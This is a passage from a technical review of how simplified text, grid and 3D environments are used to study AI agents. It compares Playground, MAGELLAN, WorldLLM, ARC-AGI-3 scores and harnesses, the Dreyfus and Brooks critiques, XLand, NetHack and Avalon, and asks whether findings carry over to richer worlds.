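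A score like that would be weak evidence that the model can recombine words it met in the room, because the agent would already be familiar with "grow cactus" even though the phrase is new to the experiment. Compound divergence fails for the same reason. Researchers calculate it from the experiment's own training set, but a language model has also been trained on a vast amount of text that nobody has sorted into atoms and compounds. Researchers who use language models therefore have to decide whether common sense is part of what they want to test, and if it isn't, they need a world in which it doesn't help.

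### Little-Zoo, where common sense is part of the test

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta et al., 2025) deliberately includes prior knowledge. It introduces Little-Zoo, a version of Playground in which observations, goals and actions are all text. For example, the prompt may set the goal of growing a lion and list water, a carrot seed, a baby lion and a baby cow. The agent has to water the seed, feed the carrot to the cow and feed the cow to the lion, which takes at least ten actions.

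The world contains water and six objects in each of four categories: furniture, plants, herbivores and carnivores. The agent never receives the categories, but anyone who knows what lions and cows eat can guess most of the rules. A goal combines one of two verbs (grasp or grow), one of the 25 objects as its target, and four objects in the scene, which gives 2 × 25⁵ = 19,531,250 goals. About 92% of them are impossible, for example because the target is missing, the goal is to grow a desk, or the scene lacks the water that all growth depends on. Grasping goals make up another 7.5%, so achievable growing goals make up less than half a percent.

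With so few useful goals, an agent that picked at random would take too long to find them. Gaven and colleagues therefore trained on a sample of 25,000 goals with a milder mix:

| Kind of goal | Share of training goals | Fewest actions needed | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 80% | – | – |
| Grasp an object | 16% | 2 | 3 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 4 | 6 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 7 | 11 |
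| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 10 | 15 |

Their agent was Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters, which they trained further by reinforcement learning. MAGELLAN is the part that decides which goal to practise next. A second copy of the language model reads a goal and predicts C(g), the probability that the agent will achieve it. MAGELLAN compares this with the prediction from an earlier version of the same copy:

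progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

The value is near zero for goals the agent has mastered or can never achieve, so the agent spends most of its time on goals where its success rate is changing. Because the predictor reads goals as text, practice at growing carrots can change its prediction for tomatoes.

Over 500,000 episodes and eight random seeds, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach 90% success in every category. A baseline that was given the true categories and a group for the impossible goals learned faster. On held-out goals, MAGELLAN's predictions of its own success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that kept a separate record for each goal. MAGELLAN's error was largest, at 0.30, for growing carnivores.

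It is hard to tell how much of this sorting came from common sense. Before training, a two-dimensional map of the model's internal representations showed no grouping of goals by category, though such a map can hide structure. After training, the groups were clear. Results were poor when the researchers froze the language model and trained only the small network on top of it. Much of the sorting therefore seems to have come from practice in Little-Zoo. Gaven and colleagues would have needed a copy of the same world with invented names to measure how much the model's prior knowledge helped.

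### What happens when only the wording changes

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related environment, Playground-Text, to study prediction instead of action. Its rooms contain water, five kinds of plant, three small herbivores and three big ones. A small herbivore needs one grown plant and a big one needs two, numbers that can't be worked out from common sense. After each action, the simulator prints a sentence such as "The objects transform into the potato", which a small language model, Phi-3-mini, has to predict.

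WorldLLM tries to improve the predictions without changing the model's weights. One copy of the model makes predictions with a list of hypotheses H in its prompt. Another copy reads recent events and proposes a new list. The score of a list is the total log-probability that the predictor gives to what actually happened:

score(H) = Σ log P(s′ | s, a, H)

A better list always replaces the old one. A worse list replaces it with probability e^(new score − old score), so the search can escape local optima. Meanwhile, a small separate network explores the room and earns more reward for events to which the predictor assigned lower probability. Levy and colleagues ran 400 rounds of 150 events each.

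They then tested the model on 168 events and counted how often the right sentence was among the three it rated most likely. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the events the exploring network had collected. Finally, they repeated the test with reworded sentences, keeping the objects and rules the same. "You are standing on the potato" became "The potato is beneath you", and "The objects transform into the potato" became "The potato results from combining the objects".

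| Event to predict | No hypotheses | Same, reworded | With hypotheses | Same, reworded | Fine-tuned | Same, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to an object | 0.82 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Picking up one object | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Holding two objects | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Growing a plant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
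| Growing a small herbivore | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Growing a big herbivore | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The first column is a reason not to assume that prior knowledge always helps. The model's training data certainly included the fact that seeds need water, yet without hypotheses the model never ranked the right sentence in its top three when a plant grew. General knowledge about plants was not enough to predict the text this particular simulator would print.

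Rewording then removed all the improvement that the hypotheses had brought in the score for growing. Levy and colleagues had expected rules in plain language to survive such a change better than fine-tuning would, but found the opposite. They also found that many of the hypotheses quoted example events in the old wording. These results come from one small model, and a stronger one might have written more general rules. Rewording also lowered the score for moving to an object from 0.82 to 0.28 with no hypotheses in the prompt, so part of the drop was unrelated to what the model had learned.

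### Meaningless names and invented rules

The sensitivity to wording complicates the most obvious way to control prior knowledge, which is to rename things. Suppose a researcher calls the cactus a "torvel". The model can no longer connect it with deserts or water, but it also has to handle an odd word, and a lower score could come from either change. Comparing four versions of the room helps to separate them:

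| | Ordinary names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Plants need water | Prior knowledge helps | The agent must find the rule |
| Plants need furniture | Prior knowledge misleads | The agent must find the rule |

With meaningless names, the two rules should be equally hard, which is a check on the design. If they are, the difference in score between the two rules under ordinary names measures how strongly the model relies on prior knowledge. Unusual words cannot explain that difference, because both of those rooms use ordinary names. An agent trained from scratch, like those in Playground, should score about the same in all four rooms.

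*Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) describes MESSENGER, a game with invented rules on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent must collect a message from one character and carry it to another while avoiding an enemy. A short manual identifies each character's role, and the roles change from game to game. In one game, a fleeing plane has the message, a stationary researcher is the destination and a ferry chases the agent. In another, the ship is the destination and the plane is the enemy. The agent has to read the manual because it can't work out which character to avoid from prior knowledge of planes or ferries.

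Nguyen and Lee also started each character's symbol as a list of random numbers, so their agent could not know which symbol was the ferry until it had watched the characters move. They kept one kind of prior knowledge by using a pretrained language model to encode the manual, which should help when a test manual says "scientist" where the training manuals said "researcher". Their agent generalised to new games better than earlier agents did in several settings. Dynalang, an earlier method with no explicit link between sentences and characters, failed on unseen games.

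Even when a game's rules are invented, an agent may pick up an unwanted prior during training. If the ferry is the enemy in most training games, for example, the agent may learn to treat ferries as enemies. One earlier method for MESSENGER includes a constraint designed to break such links between characters and roles.

A researcher can also keep ordinary names and check whether the agent looked before it answered. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 generated text worlds with 3 to 20 rooms. Agents carried out tasks in these worlds and then took a quiz on where things were, how the rooms connected and which key fitted which lock. Because a program built the worlds, it could also work out what each agent had had a chance to see. If the apple was in the kitchen and the agent had never been there, the program marked the question as unanswerable,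 so the agent got no credit for guessing the kitchen because apples are usually there.

GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks (68.8%) and got 50.2% of the quiz questions right, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B completed 34.4% of the tasks and got 58.6% of the questions right. Some of the difference in quiz scores may come from the scoring, since an agent that explores less can correctly call more questions unanswerable. Liu and colleagues concluded that reluctance to explore was a main weakness of the agents they tested.

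### ARC-AGI-3, a test without words

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a set of small 2D puzzle games without instructions. The games are designed to avoid language and outside knowledge and to rely only on "Core Knowledge", the basic notions of objects, space and number that people acquire as young children.

At each step the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours, along with the actions it may take. It has to find out what the actions do, which coloured patch it controls and what counts as winning. Later levels of a game combine the rules of earlier ones. There are 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its own evaluations, and 55 private games for a competition.

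The score rewards an agent for using few actions as well as for finishing. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system that plays these games, gives the formula. For a game with L levels of which the agent completes the first k, let W = 1 + 2 + … + L. Then:

score = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / W , Σₗ l · min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²) / W )

The sum runs over the k completed levels, aₗ is the number of actions the agent took on level l, and hₗ is the human baseline. Because of the square, slow play lowers the score sharply. In a game with six levels, an agent that completes three at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 0.29. An agent that completes all six but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25.

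The designers' tests showed that people could solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games. The scoring baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

In March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.51% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. By July the best score was 7.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same kind of minimal setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% (TecStudio, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*), but only with the adapted setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC Prize measured its score with the standard setup at 70.3%. Claude Fable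 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

Despite this rapid rise, it remains unclear how much the models drew on prior knowledge. The semi-private games are secret, but their style is public, and since March any developer has been able to train a model on similar puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which could be because it was more familiar with the public games or because they were easier.

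### What the two setups change

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary.

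OpenAI had found in July how much this mattered. After every action, the official harness threw away the reasoning that had led to it, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize later tested Astra both ways itself and found an even larger gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games at each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

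| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going by OpenAI's and ARC Prize's descriptions, the two harnesses show the model the same games but differ in what the model keeps between moves, so the gap between the columns mainly measures memory. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and close to 100% with the other, so an inability to read the grid can't explain the lower score.

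The effect of reasoning effort also depends on memory. On the Standard harness, the score rises steeply from low to maximum effort, presumably because a model that has lost its earlier conclusions has to work them out again. With the adapter, extra effort makes almost no difference, partly because scores are already near 100%. The right-hand column therefore cannot show whether more reasoning would help on harder games.

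The simplest version of the memory explanation does not easily explain the top row. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights Astra's 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the two harnesses' scores still differ by 61 points. Compaction, or some other feature of the adapter, probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

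The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored two months earlier, because the two figures come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a large improvement and comes from the model. Sol reached only 38.3% even when its reasoning was kept, so better memory alone did not make up for the weaker model.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a common interface for comparing companies' models, and argues that a truly general AI should be able to succeed with it. But the harness tests a particular skill, deciding what to write down for later. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) makes even finer distinctions between environments. It treats the same task as having a different environment if the games' description changes or if the image that can accompany each grid is left out.

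### Whether a text grid removes perception

In Playground, the agent can read from the state vector that there is a cactus at a certain position. ARC-AGI-3's grid provides only 4,096 colour numbers. The agent doesn't have to deal with blur or shadow, but it has to decide which cells belong together and which of the resulting shapes matter. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem state grounding and separates it from finding the rules by which the objects change.

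A grid is also harder to read as text than as an image, because a language model receives it as one long sequence, row after row, with vertically adjacent cells at least 64 positions apart. The model has to recover a vertical line, which a person sees at a glance, from numbers spread through the text. In *Agentick*, models did better with a character grid than with an English description, but that result does not contradict this, since the grid there contained more information.

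*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs ARC-AGI-3. This is hard to reconcile with Astra's results, because the two harnesses produced such different scores on the same grids. The claim is more plausible for the smaller models in the competition, which must run offline on a single graphics card for no more than nine hours.

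Several of the strongest competitors have the model inspect the grid with code. The first milestone prize went to Tufa Labs, whose small open model plays by writing and running Python, with the game state stored as variables (ARC Prize, 2026). Tufa Labs later won the competition with 72.56%. A program can count cells and trace outlines exactly, so the model can write code for these tasks instead of relying on its own perception of the grid.

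The observation format also affects how much of a game an agent can remember. Even at one character per cell, a frame takes 4,096 characters, so the old limit of 175,000 characters held at most 42 frames. Games can last much longer, and Astra's notes from one game refer to frame 708. A Playground-style list of objects would have taken a few hundred characters per frame, leaving room for much more of the history. Some apparent memory failures on the Standard harness may therefore result from how it presents observations.

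Astra's notes suggest that the model partly solved this for itself. ARC Prize found that it recorded the scene in its own compact code. One entry gives the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and the fact that the player is carrying nothing. This is very close to a state vector, except that the model had to work out which features to include. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

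Zeng and colleagues built the same step into their Schema harness, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and plan inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, up from 13.3% with the official one. The higher score is somewhat inflated because they reran games that went badly, using higher effort, and counted the better result. The program both describes the objects and stores what the model has learned, so the gain cannot be credited to perception or memory alone.

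Frieder (2026) reaches a similar view from the competition in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. Frieder's agent, built on an open model, tests guesses about a game with short runs of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. It has no separately trained exploration policy, unlike ExpGen on Procgen, and does not update its weights on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

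An experiment to separate perception from memory would need four conditions, with the same model playing the same games from either a grid or a list of objects, and either with or without its earlier reasoning. If the list helps only when the earlier reasoning is missing, its benefit comes mostly from saving space. If it helps equally in both cases, the model has trouble reading the grid. The games would have to be hard enough that the model scores well below 100% even in its best condition, which rules out ARC-AGI-3 for the strongest models of late 2026.

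## Whether findings carry over to richer environments

Playground agents that invented their own goals succeeded in 76% of attempts at the held-out goals, compared with 51% for agents that did not. An engineer building a household robot might want to borrow the idea, but the robot has cameras instead of a list of objects, and its owner speaks ordinary English. The result helps the engineer only if the mechanism works the same way when the agent also has to handle perception and free language, and experiments in a small world cannot test that. The risk of assuming it does depends on what the engineer takes the result to establish.

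### Three kinds of claim

Playground supports the possibility claim that an agent can use the words it knows to set itself useful practice. One well-controlled success is enough to establish that a mechanism can work, and later failures elsewhere do not refute it. But that success doesn't show whether the idea will work in a kitchen; it only suggests what to check. Playground's agents could usually judge whether they had achieved an invented goal, and 56 of the 136 sentences they could invent were achievable. With a vocabulary of thousands of words, the same method might produce almost nothing but impossible goals like "grow red lamp".

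A failure claim is that a mechanism does not work even in easy conditions. In bsuite's memory test, A2C lost the signal after 30 steps although nothing else was going on, so a researcher would not expect it to remember for longer in a busy game. The inference assumes that the small world is the easier one. In some cases this is provable. Suppose two agents face the same task, but one receives the true state s and the other only an image o, which the simulator produces with probability O(o | s). The agent with the state can always imitate the other by drawing an image from O(o | s) and doing what the other agent would do with it. Therefore:

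best possible return from the state ≥ best possible return from the image

However, this argument compares the best possible policies, which a learning algorithm may not find. If images help learning, for example by giving the agent more varied experience, the agent that receives images can perform better. A finding that agents fail in the small world carries over to a richer one only if the small world is easier to learn in as well as easier to act in.

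Claims about the size of an effect, such as the 25 points that goal imagination added in Playground, are the least likely to carry over. Even within Playground, imagination added nothing when the agent had a flat network, though the input was the same. Weak perception could also reduce the gain even if the mechanism worked as before.

### Dreyfus and the microworlds

The objection to simplified worlds is much older than Playground. Around 1970, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote programs for small artificial domains that they called microworlds. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, for instance, obeyed commands in restricted English about a simplified world of blocks. The researchers hoped to make the microworlds gradually more realistic and then join them together until they approached the real world. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the philosopher Hubert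 Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus argue that this could never have worked.

They distinguish a universe, a set of related facts, from a world, an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices. The worlds of business and theatre make sense only against a background of ordinary human concerns. These worlds are elaborations of the everyday world, so nobody could assemble the everyday world out of them. A microworld lacks even that background. Joining several microworlds produces a larger set of facts, but no everyday understanding.

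Playground represents a sofa as an object that never grows, with a 1 at a certain position in a list. It leaves out everyday facts about sofas, such as that people sit on them and try not to spill water on them. A programmer could add such facts one at a time, but each would need further facts about when it applies. Dreyfus (1998) gives the example of a rule about presents, roughly that nobody wants a second copy of something they already have. The rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and these exceptions have their own exceptions, such as a person who has too many marbles.

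Dreyfus and Dreyfus also object to the idea of neutral building blocks. Following Wittgenstein, they argue that people always divide a situation into elements for some purpose. Playground's state vector, for example, includes each object's type, colour and size because the goals are about types, colours and growth. The agent never has to find out which features of a scene matter.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Playground. Colas and colleagues use one world to compare agents that differ in a single respect, and do not propose to build a general intelligence by joining small worlds. Their comparison can be sound even if the world is not a step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus and Dreyfus were also mainly criticising programs that worked from explicit facts and rules. They considered neural networks, which learn from examples, a viable approach again, and Playground's agents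 are neural networks.

The criticism does more damage to the last step, from the small world to the large one. If everyday situations don't consist of separable parts, a researcher can't assume that a house will contain the same parts that a mechanism handled in the small world. The later history of AI fits this half of the argument, since language models acquired much of their everyday knowledge from enormous amounts of text rather than from a collection of microworlds.

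### Brooks and the hard part of intelligence

Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at the same institute, made a different objection in papers such as *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). A researcher who describes a room to a program as a list of objects has already decided what is in the room, where one thing ends and another begins, and which properties are relevant. Brooks thought making these decisions was the hard part of intelligence. He also pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that see and move well than to get from those animals to human reasoning. He recommended building complete robots from the start, however simple, and testing them in the real world.

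On this view, adding camera input to a mechanism at the end isn't enough, because the mechanism may depend on tidy input. In goal imagination, for example, the agent's reward function judges objects one by one, which works because the simulator has already separated them. A camera image of a plant in a pot on a table isn't divided into objects, and it is unclear whether the plant and the pot should count as one.

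Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agrees that creatures can control a surprising amount of intelligent activity without reasoning, by tuning their perception to the properties that matter for a task. But Kirsh argues that there is a limit to what a creature can do without concepts. If Kirsh is right, researchers need to study how agents form and combine concepts, and the difficulty of perception is no reason to avoid studying this separately from perception.

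*Intelligence without Robots* replies to Brooks that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. It proposes real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, as a complement, where experiments take less money, effort and expertise. The proposal looks even better now that many language-model agents work in terminals and web browsers. Text is the real input for these agents, so a text environment leaves nothing out. But this argument supports only software that people use outside research, and Playground is used only for experiments.

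Tasks also differ in whether perception is the hard part. In the game Alchemy, removing the need for perception and movement did not change the trained agent's score, because the agent had trouble with the chemistry. Brooks's description fits Procgen much better, since agents there have to recognise the important things in an image.

### The same task in two and three dimensions

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, tested how much the choice of world matters by training the same kind of network on the same task in a grid world and in a 3D room. The agent received instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". Each world had ten objects. In training, the agent practised picking up all ten but putting only three of them on the bed. It was then tested on putting the other seven there, which combined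 a familiar verb with familiar objects, like the goals handled best in Playground.

In the 9 by 9 grid, the agent saw every square from above and moved one square at a time. The 3D room had simulated physics, and the agent there had a first-person view and 26 actions for moving, looking and handling objects. Both agents worked from images, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about agents that receive state vectors.

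Hill and colleagues then changed the grid so that the picture moved with the agent, which always stayed in the centre. They trained five agents in each setting.

| World and viewpoint | Success in training | Success with the other seven objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view of the whole room | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Grid, 5 × 5 view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Grid, centred view that always includes the whole room | – | 0.64 |
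| 3D room, first-person view | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Agents in the 3D room generalised 23 points better than those in the ordinary grid, although both groups had learned the training task almost perfectly. Centring the view removed most of the difference. Five agents per setting is a small sample, and the effect of the 5 × 5 view is only just significant, but the larger centred view gave a similar result.

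Hill and colleagues suggest that a centred view helps because the agent is always in the same place in the picture. A bed two squares to the left looks the same wherever the agent is in the room, so the network can reuse what it has learned. With a fixed view, the network has to find the agent first and then work out where the bed is relative to it.

Two other explanations failed when tested. A 5 × 5 view hides part of the room, which might have forced the agent to remember more, but a view of the whole room worked just as well. In the grid, a carried object covers the agent, but making the agent visible did not help (0.38, compared with 0.42 when it was hidden).

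A researcher who tested only the ordinary grid might have concluded from this apparently easy world that the network can't reliably apply "put" to new objects. That conclusion would be wrong for the 3D room. The fixed view contains more information than the 5 × 5 view, so the best possible policy for it is at least as good, but the agents did not learn that policy. The problem is not specific to two dimensions, since changing the viewpoint within the grid made nearly as much difference as moving to 3D.

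The gap did not appear in every task either. When agents had to find objects by new combinations of colour and shape, they scored 0.91 in a grid and 0.97 in a 3D world, but with only five agents per setting, this difference could be due to chance.

#### Variety as a help to learning

A richer world also gives an agent more to learn from. Hill and colleagues turned the task with colours and shapes into a picture test, in which a network had to identify from a single image whether the object named in the instruction was on the left or the right. It got 80% of the new combinations right. An agent with almost the same network got all of them right when it could walk around and so see many views of each object.

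Vocabulary size also mattered. In another experiment in the 3D room, the agent had to follow instructions such as "find not a box" by choosing between two objects. Hill and colleagues varied how many object names it practised in negative instructions, then tested it on other names.

| Names practised with "not" | Success in training | Success with other names |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
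| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With six object names, the agent scored below the 0.50 expected from guessing. It seems to have taken "not a box" to mean the other objects it had practised with. With 100 names, it learned something close to the ordinary meaning of "not".

These findings apply to Playground to different degrees. An agent that receives a code for "cactus" gains little from varied views, since the code never changes. The viewpoint effect could still apply, and a researcher could test it easily by listing each object's position relative to the hand. Vocabulary is the most direct concern, because Playground has three verbs and 32 types of object. A small vocabulary can make agents look worse than they are, although small worlds are usually suspected of making them look better.

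Hill and colleagues acknowledge that even their 3D room is far simpler and more regular than reality, and that they don't explain why generalisation emerges. Their 3D agents succeeded less than two-thirds of the time when they had practised the putting task with only three objects, but over 90% of the time in a related task with about 20 practised objects.

Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025), in *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments*, used a similar agent in a 3D room with harder words. Instructions included quantities, as in "few yellow cubes", or spatial relations, as in "green cube above blue cylinder". Agents trained on all eight prepositions at once had not learned them after 3.5 million episodes, and scored 25% on held-out combinations, which is chance. Agents that learned four prepositions first and then all eight reached 76%. The world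 and the network were the same, so the failure came from the order of training. The 76% is also close to the highest score the test could show, because Lin and colleagues stopped training when agents reached 80% on the practised instructions.

### XLand, NetHack and Avalon

Other researchers have avoided the question of transfer by starting with richer worlds. They disagree about which kind of richness matters.

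DeepMind built XLand to produce agents that can play games they have never encountered. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), wanted a world with some things that never change, such as the controls and the physics, and others that vary smoothly over a vast range. Each task combines a generated 3D landscape, a goal for each player, and the other players' policies. A goal consists of one or more options, and each option lists conditions that must all be true, such as being near a purple sphere or holding a yellow one. If φᵢⱼ is 1 when condition j of option i is true and 0 otherwise, the reward at each step is:

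r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ

The minimum over an option's conditions is 1 only when all of them are true, and the maximum over the options is 1 when at least one option is true. The agent sees images but receives its goal in this symbolic form, so XLand restores perception but still leaves out free-form language.

In DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), training on a fixed mixture of tasks did not work, so Stooke and colleagues had a program propose tasks and filter them. Using ten episodes per policy, the program accepted a task only if the agent rarely did well on it, the agent did better than a policy of random actions, and random actions did not already solve it. As the agent improved, the program accepted harder tasks. Each new generation of agents also learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. Each agent in the final generation trained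 for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks.

The final agent earned some reward on every held-out task that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. This is a low bar, since an agent passes if its goal is true for a single step out of 900. Still, a small world cannot produce results this broad. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes a successor that trains agents to adapt to a new task over a few attempts, with the rules changed so that they have to adapt.

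Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, in *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), chose complex rules over realistic images. They argued that existing environments were either complex or fast, but rarely both. NetHack is fast because it draws its dungeons with text characters, and few hand-made research worlds have rules that interact in so many ways. To get past the monster Medusa, for example, a player has to cross water, which rusts armour and erases scrolls. A can of grease protects both, but a cursed can makes the player drop things, and a towel wipes the grease off.

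Küttler and colleagues would count NetHack as solved when an agent wins ten games in a row on new seeds with random characters. In 2020 they thought this was out of reach for the foreseeable future and recommended using the in-game score instead, though they note that experts can win with a very low score. NetHack also rewards outside knowledge, and players rely on guides. A language model may have read those guides, so the game is a poor test of what the model learned from play.

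*Avalon*, by Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022), criticises both designs. They consider NetHack unsuitable for research on generalisation because it takes so much specific knowledge, and its symbols do not test whether an agent can learn to see. They object that DeepMind never released XLand and that it gives the agent explicit information about its goals. Avalon is a 3D survival game in which the agent receives a small image with depth information and controls a head, a body and two hands. The reward is always the change in the agent's energy, which rises when it eats. The 20 tasks differ only in the landscape. In the climbing task, for instance, food grows only where the agent has to climb to it.

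In Avalon, a 3D environment, researchers can set almost every factor separately, including the height of cliffs, the width of gaps and the number of predators. Avalon also ran at about 7,000 steps per second, so a 3D environment can offer both control and reasonable speed. But the standard test leaves most of the variation switched off because current agents already found the test too hard.

Albrecht and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random agent gets 0 and the average of 32 human players gets 1. The agents trained only on the 16 basic tasks, not on the four compositional tasks, which require several basic skills in sequence.

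| Agent | Training steps | Basic tasks | Compositional tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50 million | 0.202 | 0.017 |
| DreamerV2, which learns a model of the world | 50 million | 0.244 | 0.016 |
| IMPALA | 50 million | 0.247 | 0.027 |
| IMPALA | 500 million | 0.274 | 0.042 |
| IMPALA, without gradually rising difficulty | 50 million | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The low scores on compositional tasks may reflect weak individual skills rather than a failure to combine them. If an agent gets past a single obstacle about 27% of the time, it would get past two in a row about 7% of the time and three about 2% of the time, even if it combined the skills perfectly. This is only a rough comparison, because the scores are not exactly success rates. It illustrates why researchers wanted small worlds. Playground's agents had mastered the parts before the test, so a failure on a new combination pointed more specifically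 to a problem with combining them.

A score of zero does not always mean that an algorithm cannot learn a task. IMPALA scored zero on every task when training difficulty did not rise, but reached 72% of the human score on the easiest task when it did. Albrecht and colleagues also found agents opening doors by jumping while holding the latch, so a good score did not always show that an agent had learned the intended skill.

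The designs restore different parts of what Playground leaves out:

| World | What the agent observes | How it learns its goal | What the researcher can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | list of object features | sentence from a small grammar | words, rules and held-out goals |
| NetHack | symbols and English messages | fixed by the game or chosen task | random seed |
| XLand | images | logical formula | landscape, goals and other players |
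| Avalon | images with depth | the same reward in every task | nearly every feature of the landscape |

#### Worlds that a network generates

A newer approach replaces the simulator with a neural network. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025), for example, turns a written description into a scene, then produces each new frame in response to the user's movements. Such a system can give an agent far more kinds of scenery than programmers could build by hand.

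A generated world is much less suitable than a simulator for controlled experiments. A simulator stores the position of a sofa as a number, which a researcher can change without changing anything else. A generated world has no such number, so asking for the same room with the sofa moved may also change the light or the walls. The researcher also has no exact record of whether a plant grew, so another program has to judge this from the images, and it can be wrong.

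Agents that play many existing 3D games offer another kind of evidence. According to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, DeepMind's SIMA 2 can navigate and solve problems in several virtual worlds. The games researcher Julian Togelius called the result interesting because earlier attempts to build one system for many games had not succeeded, but he also said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games."

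### Whether rankings of methods persist

Many researchers would settle for knowing whether the better of two methods in a small world is also better in a large one, even if the size of the difference changes.

The best-known evidence that findings carry over concerns Rainbow, an agent that adds six improvements to DQN. Its designers tested it on 57 Atari games, which took a lot of computing power. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) repeated the analysis on a few classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and on MinAtar, a set of miniature versions of Atari games. The combined improvements still generally outperformed plain DQN, though the value of each improvement varied between tasks. They concluded that small environments can yield scientific insights, and that relying on large ones excludes researchers with little computing power.

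In other cases, the rankings clearly reverse. Bootstrapped DQN, for example, did best on bsuite's exploration test but did worse than plain DQN on Procgen, where the many levels add a kind of uncertainty that bsuite's one fixed world lacks. Rankings should carry over better when the simpler environment includes the difficulty that separates the methods in the richer one.

Agents' rankings can change between tasks even within one world. In Avalon, IMPALA and DreamerV2 were level on average after 50 million steps, but DreamerV2 scored higher on climbing down (0.290 to 0.173) and IMPALA scored higher on jumping (0.309 to 0.234). Testing on only one of these tasks would have made one agent look clearly better overall.

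Sometimes the ranking of two methods appears to reverse between environments only because of noise. Suppose method A is truly 5 points better than method B in both a small and a large world, and a researcher runs each method five times in each world, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. The difference between the two averages in each world then has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so B scores higher by chance about 21% of the time. In about a third of such studies, one method will score higher in the small world and the other in the large world.

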